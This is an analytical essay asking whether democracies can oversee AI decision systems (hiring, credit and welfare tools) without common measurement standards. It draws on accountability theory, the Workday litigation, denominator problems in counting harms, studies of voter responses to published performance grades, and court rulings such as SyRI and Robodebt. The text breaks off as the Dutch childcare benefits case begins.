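# Can democracies oversee AI decision systems without common measurement standards?

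## What is democratic oversight of an AI system, and where does measurement enter?

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the arrangements through which citizens, and the bodies they elect or the law appoints, can learn what an AI system does, question the people responsible for it and impose consequences. It matters most for AI decision systems, which combine software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people with the organisation and staff that use it. Examples include systems that grade job applications, score borrowers for a bank or select benefit claims for fraud checks. The definition includes staff because the same software can have very different effects depending on how they use it. For example, a recruiter in one office may read every application, while nobody in another opens those with a low grade.

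### What scale changes

Managers and officials made such decisions long before computers, but software can apply a single rule to many more cases. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises court filings in which Workday, a US company, says it sells its hiring platform to more than 11,500 organisations. One optional feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday has told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform during the period in dispute, which began in September 2020. That figure includes rejections in which AI played no part.

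Each applicant sees only their own case. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. Any one of those employers may have had a good reason. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that whether the software disadvantages applicants over forty is a question about the whole group, not about each member. She has not found that it does. In November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argued, among other things, that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This also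 suggests that an applicant can tell little about the software from outside.

Such systems are now common, though estimates of their use vary by source. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a survey of 1,908 human-resources staff by SHRM, a US association for the profession, found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells CV templates, found that 73% use it in hiring decisions. In finance, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts the use of AI in modelling credit risk at 54%, apparently including pilots. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and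 the intelligence agencies do not have to report theirs.

### Oversight as a relation of account

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Researchers on algorithms have since adopted this definition. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, whereas today the authorities are supposed to account to citizens.

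When a court holds an employer to account for grading applicants by software, the employer first has to supply information: what the software does, whom it graded and how. Then comes debate, in which the court can press for more information and challenge what it hears. Finally, the court judges, and the employer may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. For the same reason, he does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability. A city's public register of its algorithms may be useful, but no particular body has to read it and no official has to answer for what is in it.

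Andrew Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and notes that writers on the subject usually focus on the request for information and the reply, and often leave out the debate. Kun also adds a final step, updating the system, because accountability is meant to improve future conduct. *Accountability Capture* (2025) extends the information stage to almost any record that helps someone give an account to a forum, from technical logs to descriptions of how an organisation works. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside developers and regulators, and notes that courts often settle disputes over harm.

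The actor is not always easy to identify. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute and attributes them to the recruiters at each employer, while Mobley argues that employers hand part of the decision to the software. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, a long-standing one in large organisations.

The forums differ a good deal in what they can do:

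- Voters can remove a government, but only at elections and on its whole record, of which an algorithm at the benefits office is a small part.
- Legislatures can summon ministers, demand reports, withhold money and change the law.
- Courts can compel evidence and order remedies, though only in the cases that people bring. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, with an exception for court orders, so a judge can reach records that a journalist cannot.
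- Regulators hold standing powers over an industry, which may include inspections and fines, and need not wait for a victim to sue.
- Public audit offices examine how government bodies spend money and perform. Most of them can expose a failure and recommend a remedy but, as Bovens notes, cannot enforce it, and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.
- The press can ask anyone anything and compel nobody. Its sanction is publicity, which Bovens counts as a real consequence.

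In *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024), Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that holding developers and users to account leaves out the decision whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. He sets three minimum conditions for government systems: the public must know about them, they must operate under validly enacted law, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise them. His objection is compatible with Bovens's account, which treats accountability as explaining conduct after the fact and classes public participation in decisions separately. Measurements of how well a system performs can inform the decision whether to use it, but they aren't enough to settle it.

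### Metrics, audits and standards

Oversight requires measurement as soon as a forum asks for information. Suppose a member of Congress wants to know how fast federal use of AI is growing. GovExec reports 1,757 uses for 2024, so the rise to 3,611 is an increase of 105%. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* starts from roughly 2,133, which makes the increase about 69%, and adds that the reporting rules changed between the two counts. Agencies must manage the risks of uses labeled "high-impact", but FedScoop found that they vary substantially in which uses they disclose under that label.

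A metric is a rule for turning observations of a system into a number. A common metric for hiring tools is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. New York City has written this ratio into law. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a metric attached. People use benchmarks to compare AI models, for example by asking several chatbots the same 500 legal questions and counting the right answers.

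An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who does not run it. The auditor may calculate metrics, and may also read contracts or interview staff. Kun traces audits of algorithms back to studies of discrimination in which two testers who differed only in a trait such as ethnicity approached the same landlord. A pattern of unequal treatment across many pairs is much stronger evidence of discrimination than a single case.

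The word "standard" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out how to do or test something. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment have their products tested against such documents because, as Kun points out, customers will not buy a hotspot that works with only some of their devices. In the European Union, a "harmonised standard" has some legal force, since the law presumes that a firm that follows it complies. A legal standard is a test that a court applies to conduct. The classic example is "reasonable care", which means the care that a sensible person would have taken in the same position. It contains no number, and a judge or jury can apply it to a machine that no technical standard covers.

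Whether a number deserves trust depends on its reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree, and its validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan illustrate both with a commercial system that rates American teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores. One teacher's score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 within a year. Teaching rarely changes that much, so the score looks unreliable. Teachers in poorly funded districts also tended to score low, which Jacobs and Mulligan attribute more to conditions outside the classroom than to the teaching. This is a problem of validity, and it could exist even if scores held steady from year to year.

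Agreeing on a measure solves neither problem. If every school district in a country adopted the same bad score, the results would be comparable but still wrong. (Whether the benchmarks for AI models are valid is a separate dispute.) Jacobs and Mulligan also argue that choosing a measure is an act of government. Once a supplier builds one understanding of "teacher quality" into the software, that understanding applies to everyone, and few people know that anyone chose it.

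### Four things that can be common

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites two official surveys. One, from early 2025, found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The other, published by the financial regulator and the central bank in 2024, put the figure for financial firms at around 75%. Both could be right, because they covered different sets of firms. It is fair but vague to say that the surveys lack a "common standard", because the people who report figures and the people who judge them can agree or disagree on four things: the definition of what is counted, the counting procedure, the reporting format, and the pass mark, which is the value that triggers a legal or practical consequence.

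An invented hiring tool makes the difference plain. It grades 1,000 applicants.

| Grade | Under 40 (600 applicants) | 40 and over (400 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 120 | 60 |
| Good | 180 | 124 |
| Fair or low | 300 | 216 |

An impact ratio can't be calculated until "selected" is defined. If only "strong" counts, the tool selects 20% of the younger applicants and 15% of the older ones, for a ratio of 0.75. If "good" counts too, the same tool selects 50% and 46%, and the ratio rises to 0.92. This question came up in the Workday case, where Judge Lin asked whether anything below "strong" amounts to the denial of a recommendation and told the two sides to try to settle it.

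Even when the parties agree on a definition, different procedures can produce different numbers. Someone has to decide which months to include and how to determine people's ages. Judge Lin thought graduation years might stand in for age; Workday said in November 2026 that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age at all, because the data did not include it. Someone must also decide whether to pool employers or analyse them separately. In an earlier case about promotions at the retailer Costco, the company's expert wanted a separate analysis for each region, but the court preferred a national one. The choice affects fairness to the parties. It also affects reliability, since at an employer with ten older applicants, one changed grade can move their selection rate by ten percentage points.

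How an employer reports the result determines what outsiders can do with it. Readers who prefer the stricter definition can work out 0.75 in a minute if the employer publishes the whole table, but not if it publishes only the figure 0.92.

Two employers could agree on all of this and still make different decisions. Suppose both count "strong" and "good" as selection, include every applicant over the same twelve months, publish the full table, and arrive at 0.92. The first has a policy of withdrawing any tool that scores below 0.80, so it keeps the tool. The second has set its limit at 0.95, so it switches the tool off. More data would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how large a gap between age groups is tolerable in return for whatever the tool saves them. The law may not resolve it either, because the test that Judge Lin set out requires a "significant" disparate impact on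 the protected group but puts no figure on "significant".

A forum might therefore need some of the four (definition, procedure, form of reporting, pass mark) and manage without the rest. Bovens observes that forums generally demand different information and apply different criteria, so there is no reason to expect them all to need the same ones. A court may get by on a definition that the two sides' experts accept for a single case, whereas a voter who wants to compare two cities has no experts to call and depends on what the cities chose to publish. The question for each forum is which of the four it must share with others before it can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences.

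## Why are common measures thought necessary, and do they help voters elsewhere?

Many writers on AI policy believe that democracies cannot oversee AI decision systems properly until governments and companies agree on how to measure them. The case for this has five steps, which different authors defend separately:

1. A forum can judge only what it can learn.
2. A harm that falls on many people, a little on each, shows only in aggregate figures.
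3. An aggregate needs a numerator (how often the harm happened) and a denominator (how often it could have happened), and everyone must count both in the same way.
4. A forum that wants to judge one system better or worse than another, or than the same system last year, needs comparable figures.
5. Oversight of systems that decide about millions of people therefore needs common measures.

The first four are largely right, though each has exceptions. The fifth goes further, because it treats something useful to a forum as necessary.

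### What a forum can learn

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments were failing to govern AI partly because they knew too little about it. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI mostly convened experts, which was slow and irregular. They wanted permanent public teams to repeatedly measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have.

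However, a forum can often judge the people behind a system without knowing how well it works, and numbers become hard to avoid only when the dispute is about performance. A court can rule against a benefits agency partly because the agency cannot explain a decision. A legislature can ask whether any law authorised the system. The minimum conditions that Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets for government systems (public knowledge, a valid legal basis and an independent supervisor) involve no performance figures.

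Many disputes about AI are of that kind. Derek Mobley's hundred or so rejections could not show on their own whether Workday's software disadvantages older applicants. Some widespread harms can be proved without statistics from a single document, such as a line of code that rejects everyone over sixty. Courts and parliaments have acted on individual cases and documents without a common metric. But a machine-learning system derives its scoring from past data and seldom contains a line like that, so outsiders usually have to infer discrimination from results.

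The scale of a harm makes statistics necessary, but it takes a further argument to show that different organisations must compile them in the same way. A court, for example, can rely on figures that experts compile for one lawsuit and nobody else uses.

### The denominator problem

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026), Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, notes that reported AI harms could double in a year for several reasons. Systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use. These explanations call for very different policies, and a count of harms cannot show which ones apply.

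The choice of denominator can change which of two hiring tools looks worse. Suppose a labour ministry receives 40 complaints about tool A and 10 about tool B in a year. By that count, A looks four times as bad. But if A screened 400,000 applications and B only 20,000, B drew five times as many complaints per application. People can also apply for more than one job. If A's applications came from 50,000 people and B's from 20,000, A drew more complaints per person.

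| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 40 | 10 |
| Applications screened | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Complaints per 10,000 applications | 1 | 5 |
| People who applied | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Complaints per 10,000 people | 8 | 5 |

Both denominators are valid. An engineer would divide by applications to find how often the software goes wrong, while a job-seeker would divide by people to find the chance of trouble in a year. But if suppliers can choose which rate to report, A's supplier will prefer complaints per application, which gives 1 instead of 8. A minister who compared that 1 with B's 5 complaints per 10,000 people would be comparing a rate per application with a rate per person.

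Complaints are also not the same as harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use a system, how often it does harm each time, and how readily anyone reports the harm. For the hiring tools this gives a simple product:

complaints = applications × share wrongly rejected × share of those that lead to a complaint

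Suppose both tools wrongly reject 1% of applications, which makes 4,000 for A and 200 for B. If one wrongful rejection in 100 leads to a complaint about A, and one in 20 about B, the ministry receives 40 complaints about A and 10 about B. The tools are equally bad, but B attracts five times as many complaints per wrongful rejection. This may be only because the employers that use B tell applicants that software graded them, in which case those employers look worse in the ministry's figures for being open.

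Santoro thinks the problem is largely solved for self-driving cars. US companies have to report crashes, and there are records of miles driven, so regulators can compare crashes per million miles between companies and years. Even so, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in safety statistically.

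In hiring, nobody knows the total number of decisions involving AI, which overseers need as a denominator. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but this counts companies rather than decisions. US employers generally do not have to disclose when AI took part in screening, suppliers do not report volumes, and no regulator tracks automated hiring decisions at scale. Workday's figure of 1.1 billion rejections does not provide the total either, because it includes rejections in which AI played no part.

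In hospitals, the difficulty is choosing a denominator for the rate of harm. One option is to count every AI output, including the hundreds during a single stay that no doctor sees. Another is to count every clinical decision in which the system made a recommendation and a clinician responded. The coarsest is to count every patient encounter during which an AI system was running. Santoro observes that each would give a different rate for the same harms and imply a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output mainly measures the software, while a rate per decision also reflects the clinicians who accepted or ignored its advice. Santoro wants any such rate broken down by race, gender and insurance status, because an average can hide a high rate in one group. He concedes that even an accurate rate would not show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require a comparison with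 patients treated without AI.

Public-health officials would object that they already track and respond to outbreaks using incomplete data. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply this approach to AI. They divide the emergence of a type of incident into six phases and ask a panel of experts to judge which phase it has reached, using incident reports, statistical tools and their own knowledge. They tried this on self-driving cars, where mandatory reporting provides true rates to check against, and concluded that an informed panel could reach useful judgements. They also tried it on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Mengesha and colleagues likewise estimate trends from imperfect public data, and keep an "Unclassifiable" category for cases they cannot classify from the data.

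These methods may well be good enough to warn of a problem. A ministry that sees complaints about one tool climb from 4 to 40 has a reason to investigate, however many decisions the tool made, and one death can justify an inquiry. The methods are much less suited to deciding which of two tools is worse. Success with self-driving cars is also weak evidence about hiring, where there is no true rate to check the panel against.

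### Comparing one system with another

Clark, then at OpenAI, said in the Stanford HAI interview *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020) that AI was a little like a car industry that had never standardised horsepower. One company could advertise an engine with 100,000 "foxpower" and another an engine with 700,000 "flypower", and buyers would be unable to tell which was stronger.

However, outside testers can produce comparable figures without any agreement among the companies. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that their performance varied by gender and skin type. IBM, whose system was among those tested, responded by updating it. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic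 groups. The results were comparable because NIST put every system through the same procedure. Whittlestone and Clark, who describe both projects, wanted governments to run such tests continuously and publish rankings that would push companies to compete on fairness.

Face recognition suits this method because an examiner can feed the same photographs to every product. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have privileged access to company information, and testing face recognition requires only an ordinary customer's access. That access is not enough for a hiring tool, because although an examiner can send it test applications, an impact ratio in actual use depends on who applied and what recruiters did with the grades. Only the employers and their supplier hold those records. To compare employers, an overseer needs either the power to collect the records or a rule that makes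 every employer count the same way.

Some forums never need the comparison. For example, learning that a rival was worse does little to help a judge decide whether an employer discriminated unlawfully. A comparison on one scale can also mislead. Clark himself warned in the same interview that a face-recognition system with a good overall score may be "weirdly bad at recognizing one particular group".

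### What governments have built since 2021

Parts of the 2021 proposal now exist. Whittlestone and Clark asked for national monitoring of concrete cases of harm, modelled on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that the Partnership on AI had recently launched. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) used a copy of that database with 1,365 records, which it treats as a sample of publicly visible failures, not a census. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists thousands of documented harms. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested counting the AI systems in use in each sector. The US inventory of federal AI uses does this, but only for the government's own systems. The UK has founded an AI Security Institute, and its national measurement laboratory, NPL, has reviewed AI testing and assurance in *Getting the Measure of AI* (2026).

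Most of this work consists of cataloguing AI incidents, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, categorise, monitor and report them differently. The continuous public testing of deployed systems that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind is still rare for systems that make decisions about people.

They also warned that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to anyone who makes decisions. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful systems, surprised lawmakers would legislate in a hurry, and industry would fund measurement schemes that served its own commercial interests.

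### When everyone counts the wrong thing

Something like the prediction about industry has happened in measuring how much AI saves the state. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published *Measuring up*, a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims that AI makes public services more productive. UK government estimates of the possible savings reach £45 billion a year and have informed spending decisions. Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, summarises the findings in an article also called *Measuring up*. She writes that the AI industry shapes much of what researchers study and how they present it.

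Most of the studies count hours or money saved and do not examine whether the service improved. Some ask staff to estimate the time AI saved them, with no option for tasks that took longer. Others use AI to assess which tasks AI can do, which Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* calls a circular dynamic. Parker gives the example of software that transcribes social workers' meetings. The social workers hoped to spend the time it saved with the people they look after, but some managers thought of giving them more cases instead. The hours saved would be the same either way, but the effect on children and families might be quite different.

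Hours saved is one of the easiest measures for departments to share, but a parliament with figures from every ministry might still not know whether anyone was better off. Common methods can also spread mistakes. In *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, Markson (2026) reports a warning in a briefing that the civil service now has tools that automate current ways of estimating productivity, which amplifies the influence of single studies.

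The institute recommends reporting ranges instead of single figures, using several methods instead of one, and measuring service quality, errors and equal access as well as time and cost. It also stresses that the same tool can save time in one organisation and add work in another. There may therefore be no single comparable number for each product. Shared definitions are still needed, because two councils will find out that the same software helps one and burdens the other only if both count hours in the same way.

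### Why distrusted officials turn to numbers

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From 1936 the law allowed federal flood projects only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps' projects and its arithmetic, and federal agencies responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers were just as able to calculate, but they belonged to a secure and respected elite and could rely more on their own judgement.

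An AI supplier that few people trust, or a welfare agency after a scandal, is in a position more like the Corps'. A public rule for calculating a result gives critics something to check and makes favouritism harder. Porter's history helps explain why people so often demand common measures from unpopular institutions, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are accurate. A formula can also protect the official who applies it, because someone who can say "I followed the method" has less need to defend the decision. The debate that Bovens places at the centre of accountability may then never take place.

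In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens consider what such numbers leave out. Commensuration is their word for turning different qualities into quantities on one scale, as a price does. It makes comparison possible by discarding whatever does not fit the scale. Espeland also studied a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell Yavapai reservation. Government planners tried to weigh the land against the project's other costs and benefits. Many Yavapai held that their land had no equivalent in money, so a higher price would not have met their objection.

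Counting the labour ministry's 40 complaints loses the same kind of information. One may come from a nurse who could not find work for a year and another from a student who received a confusing email, but each counts as one complaint. The ministry could publish the complaints beside the total, which would preserve some of that information. If it stopped counting, it could no longer say which tool was worse.

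### English councils

Common measures can help only the overseers who use them. Voters are a demanding test of whether people will use them, because voters don't have to read them. The best evidence on how voters respond comes from councils and schools, for which governments have published comparable scores for years.

From 2002, the Audit Commission, an independent body that monitored English local government, graded each of the larger councils in a Comprehensive Performance Assessment. It used a single scale with five grades, originally "poor", "weak", "fair", "good" and "excellent". The councils thus shared a definition of performance, a procedure, a form of reporting and grade boundaries that voters could use as pass marks.

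In *Public Management at the Ballot Box*, James and John (2007) studied the local elections of 2003, the first after the grades came out. Residents might have turned against a badly run council anyway because they could see the uncollected rubbish, so the study controlled for an unpublicised measure of changes in performance. It also controlled for local taxes, the local economy and whether the council's ruling party governed nationally. Ruling parties in "poor" councils lost a substantial share of the vote, while those in the top category made no gain of similar size. The controls make it more likely that voters were reacting to the published grade, but they cannot rule out the influence of everything else residents knew. A single election soon after a much-publicised launch might also have been unusual.

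The effect lasted. Boyne, James and colleagues (2009), in *Democracy and Government Performance*, followed the ratings to 2007, by which time stars had replaced the verbal grades. They analysed 276 elections in 134 councils, comparing each council with itself over time so that lasting differences between places would not distort the result. The ruling party or coalition won about 3.4 percentage points less of the vote after a low rating (zero or one star) than after a middling one (two stars). Three or four stars brought no significant further gain.

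Boyne and colleagues also tried a finer measure, a service score from 0 to 100, and found no relation between it and the vote. Residents' satisfaction in official surveys made no detectable difference either. They conclude that voters respond to broad levels of performance rather than fine gradations. That is plausible, but the star rating was also the only one of these measures the public could easily find, and half of it came from inspectors' judgement of a council's ability to improve. Voters might have ignored the finer score because they never saw it.

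### Test scores and school boards

Berry and Howell (2007), in *Accountability and Local Elections*, studied a case in which it should be easy to hold politicians to account. American school boards have one main job, and a statewide test gives voters a direct measure of how well they do it. Berry and Howell collected the results of 499 races in South Carolina in 2000, 2002 and 2004. For each precinct, they compared the past year's change in test scores at the nearest schools with the vote for sitting board members who faced an opponent.

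In 2000 voters seemed to reward improvement. Sitting members won about three percentage points more of the vote in precincts where scores had risen by 3.8 percentile points than in precincts where scores had fallen by 4. District-wide changes made no difference, which suggests that voters were thinking of their own neighbourhood's schools. In 2002 and 2004 Berry and Howell found no such effect, even when they tried other measures, such as graduation rates and the share of pupils who failed.

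The result for 2000 is fairly weak. It was significant only at the 10% level, and even if scores never mattered, there would be about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of finding such a result in at least one of three independent elections. But candidates behaved that year as though scores mattered. Berry and Howell estimate that members whose districts had done badly were 13 percentage points less likely to stand again than members whose districts had done well, and those who did stand were 18 points more likely to face a challenger. Those effects also disappeared in the later elections.

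In *Accountability Lost*, an Education Next article for general readers, Berry and Howell suspect that press coverage was the main reason. In 2000, 45% of newspaper articles about the races mentioned test scores, compared with 30% and 34% in the two later elections, and reporters had begun to write about scoring errors and security breaches. Timing may also have contributed, since the 2000 scores came out in late October, just before the vote. The state had also changed its reports to parents, which from 2001 led with one of five grades. In 2002 the education department announced that 80% of schools were average or better.

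That last change matters for choosing a pass mark, because English voters punished low grades, whereas South Carolina's scale gave few schools a low one. If this explanation is right, a simple label helps voters only when the pass mark is strict enough that some of those rated fail. The English evidence gives less support for blaming the press. Boyne and colleagues coded 653 newspaper articles about council ratings and found that the tone of coverage did not change the ratings' effect on voters.

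Later American studies have had mixed results. Payson (2016), in *When Are Local Incumbents Held Accountable for Government Performance?*, studied Californian school elections from 2003 to 2012. In presidential election years, sitting members whose districts had improved strongly were re-elected at a rate about 8% higher than those whose districts had fallen well behind. In other years scores made no difference. Turnout fell from roughly 32% in presidential years to under 15% in odd-numbered ones, and Payson suggests that teachers and others with their own priorities dominate the vote when turnout is low. Her explanation does not fit South Carolina very well, since scores had no effect there in 2004, a presidential year.

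Payson also reports that Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz found no effect of school performance on board elections in Ohio, and that Barrows found that narrowly earning the top label in Florida helped sitting members, while other grade boundaries had no effect. That is almost the reverse of the English pattern. In North Carolina, John Holbein found that a federal "failing" label raised turnout at the next school board election by 5 to 8 percentage points. But Sparks (2015) reports in *Educational Accountability* that the extra voters were mainly affluent people who had said they were likely to vote anyway.

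Published common measures can therefore change votes, but they do so irregularly, and usually by only a few percentage points. The effects might be smaller for AI, because a school board is responsible for little besides schools, while an algorithm is only a small part of a council's record. Voters may also punish the wrong people. In Brookings' *Test scores and school boards*, Payson cautions that boards probably have only a modest ability to raise achievement, so removing members when scores fall may not be desirable. A council that bought its software from a supplier under national government rules could fairly say that it, too, had limited control over the results.

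## Have courts, parliaments and public auditors managed without common metrics?

Courts, parliaments and audit offices need common metrics less than voters do, because they can demand documents and question the people responsible. Since 2017, several have stopped or condemned automated systems even though there was no agreed measure of how well those systems worked. They asked whether the law allowed the decisions, whether the people affected could learn the reasons, and whether the evidence supported the decision in each person's case. These cases are the best evidence that oversight can work without common measures, but most of them took years, in one case partly because nobody had counted the harm.

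### Secret models in court

From 2014, Dutch law let the Minister of Social Affairs combine records from municipalities, the tax office and benefit agencies to look for fraud. The system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. Its risk model gave a case points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for less common signs. Cases above a set threshold became potential hits. Analysts removed false alarms, and the minister could then send a "risk report" on a person to participating agencies without anyone having to tell that person. The government used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem districts.

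A coalition of civil-society groups and two individuals sued the state in March 2018, and a trade-union federation joined them. The state said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing files, but would not disclose the model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. An intrusion on that right has to be proportionate to its purpose. The judges could not tell whether this one was, since they could not see the indicators or the model, and the law had no safeguards to make up for the secrecy. The government did not appeal.

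The court reached this result without an error rate. The claimants had argued that SyRI's projects had caught little fraud, but the judges said human-rights law does not require a state to prove in advance that such a tool works. They also saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on low income or an immigration background, and said they could not assess whether the government had dealt with it. The missing information counted against the state because the state had to justify the intrusion. But the ruling did not decide whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it left the government free to try again with the same model and better safeguards.

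Houston's school district had a common metric but lost a ruling on much the same ground. The software company SAS sold it teacher ratings of the kind that Jacobs and Mulligan criticise, and the district used them in dismissal decisions. SAS treated its calculations as a trade secret. A teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014, and their expert could not reproduce the scores from the material available. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial because teachers facing dismissal had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Correcting one teacher's score could also change others', which gave the district a reason to leave known mistakes alone.

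Smith rejected the Houston teachers' separate claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, because the constitutional test is very lenient and a crude measure can pass it. The teachers therefore won on whether anyone could check the arithmetic but lost on validity, which was arguably the more serious problem. The district settled in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

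Neither ruling went into much detail about what a good explanation would contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave more detail in February 2025, in a case brought by a customer whom the judgment calls CK. An Austrian mobile operator had refused CK a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information, and CK then tried to have that ruling enforced.

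The EU court ruled that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, which of their data it used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. Telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. For example, a company might tell an applicant that they would have got the contract with one late payment instead of three. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

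An explanation of this kind needs no common metric. It lets CK spot a wrong entry in the file or challenge the use of a particular fact. It doesn't show how often the same model rejects people who would have paid their bills, or whether the model does so more often in one part of Vienna than another, so a company could explain every rejection honestly and still run a bad scoring system.

### A calculation with no basis in law

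Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, with no machine learning. Starting with a pilot in 2015, the government's welfare agency compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the agency could spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

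Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 while correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation would count A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, and the agency would ask for money back. The method is right only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

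In 2017 much of the public argument was about the scheme's error rate. Critics put it at 20%, because about a fifth of the people who received the first letters turned out to owe nothing. The government replied that the letters only asked for information, so a letter to someone who owed nothing was not an error. Agreeing on a definition of error would not have settled whether the agency could lawfully demand money based on an average. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that year that it could not. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, few other recipients could learn of them.

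In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato over a debt of less than A$3,000, the government conceded that an average did not prove she had been overpaid in any particular fortnight. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, then investigated how the scheme had lasted so long. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation.

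A legal challenge to one small debt could end the whole scheme because the fault lay in a rule that the agency applied to everyone. The scale of automation made the harm worse, but it also meant that a single ruling affected hundreds of thousands of people. A machine-learning system seldom contains such a rule, so one person's case may reveal little about the others. The commission also thought lawsuits were not enough, and recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government.

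### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parliaments can investigate an entire policy, including the people who ordered it. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. From 2013, under political pressure to stop fraud, it tightened its checks by using a model to select applications for staff to check by hand. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. In separate operations against suspected childcare agencies, the authority stopped payments to whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. It often reclaimed an entire year's allowance because of a small mistake, such as an unpaid contribution.

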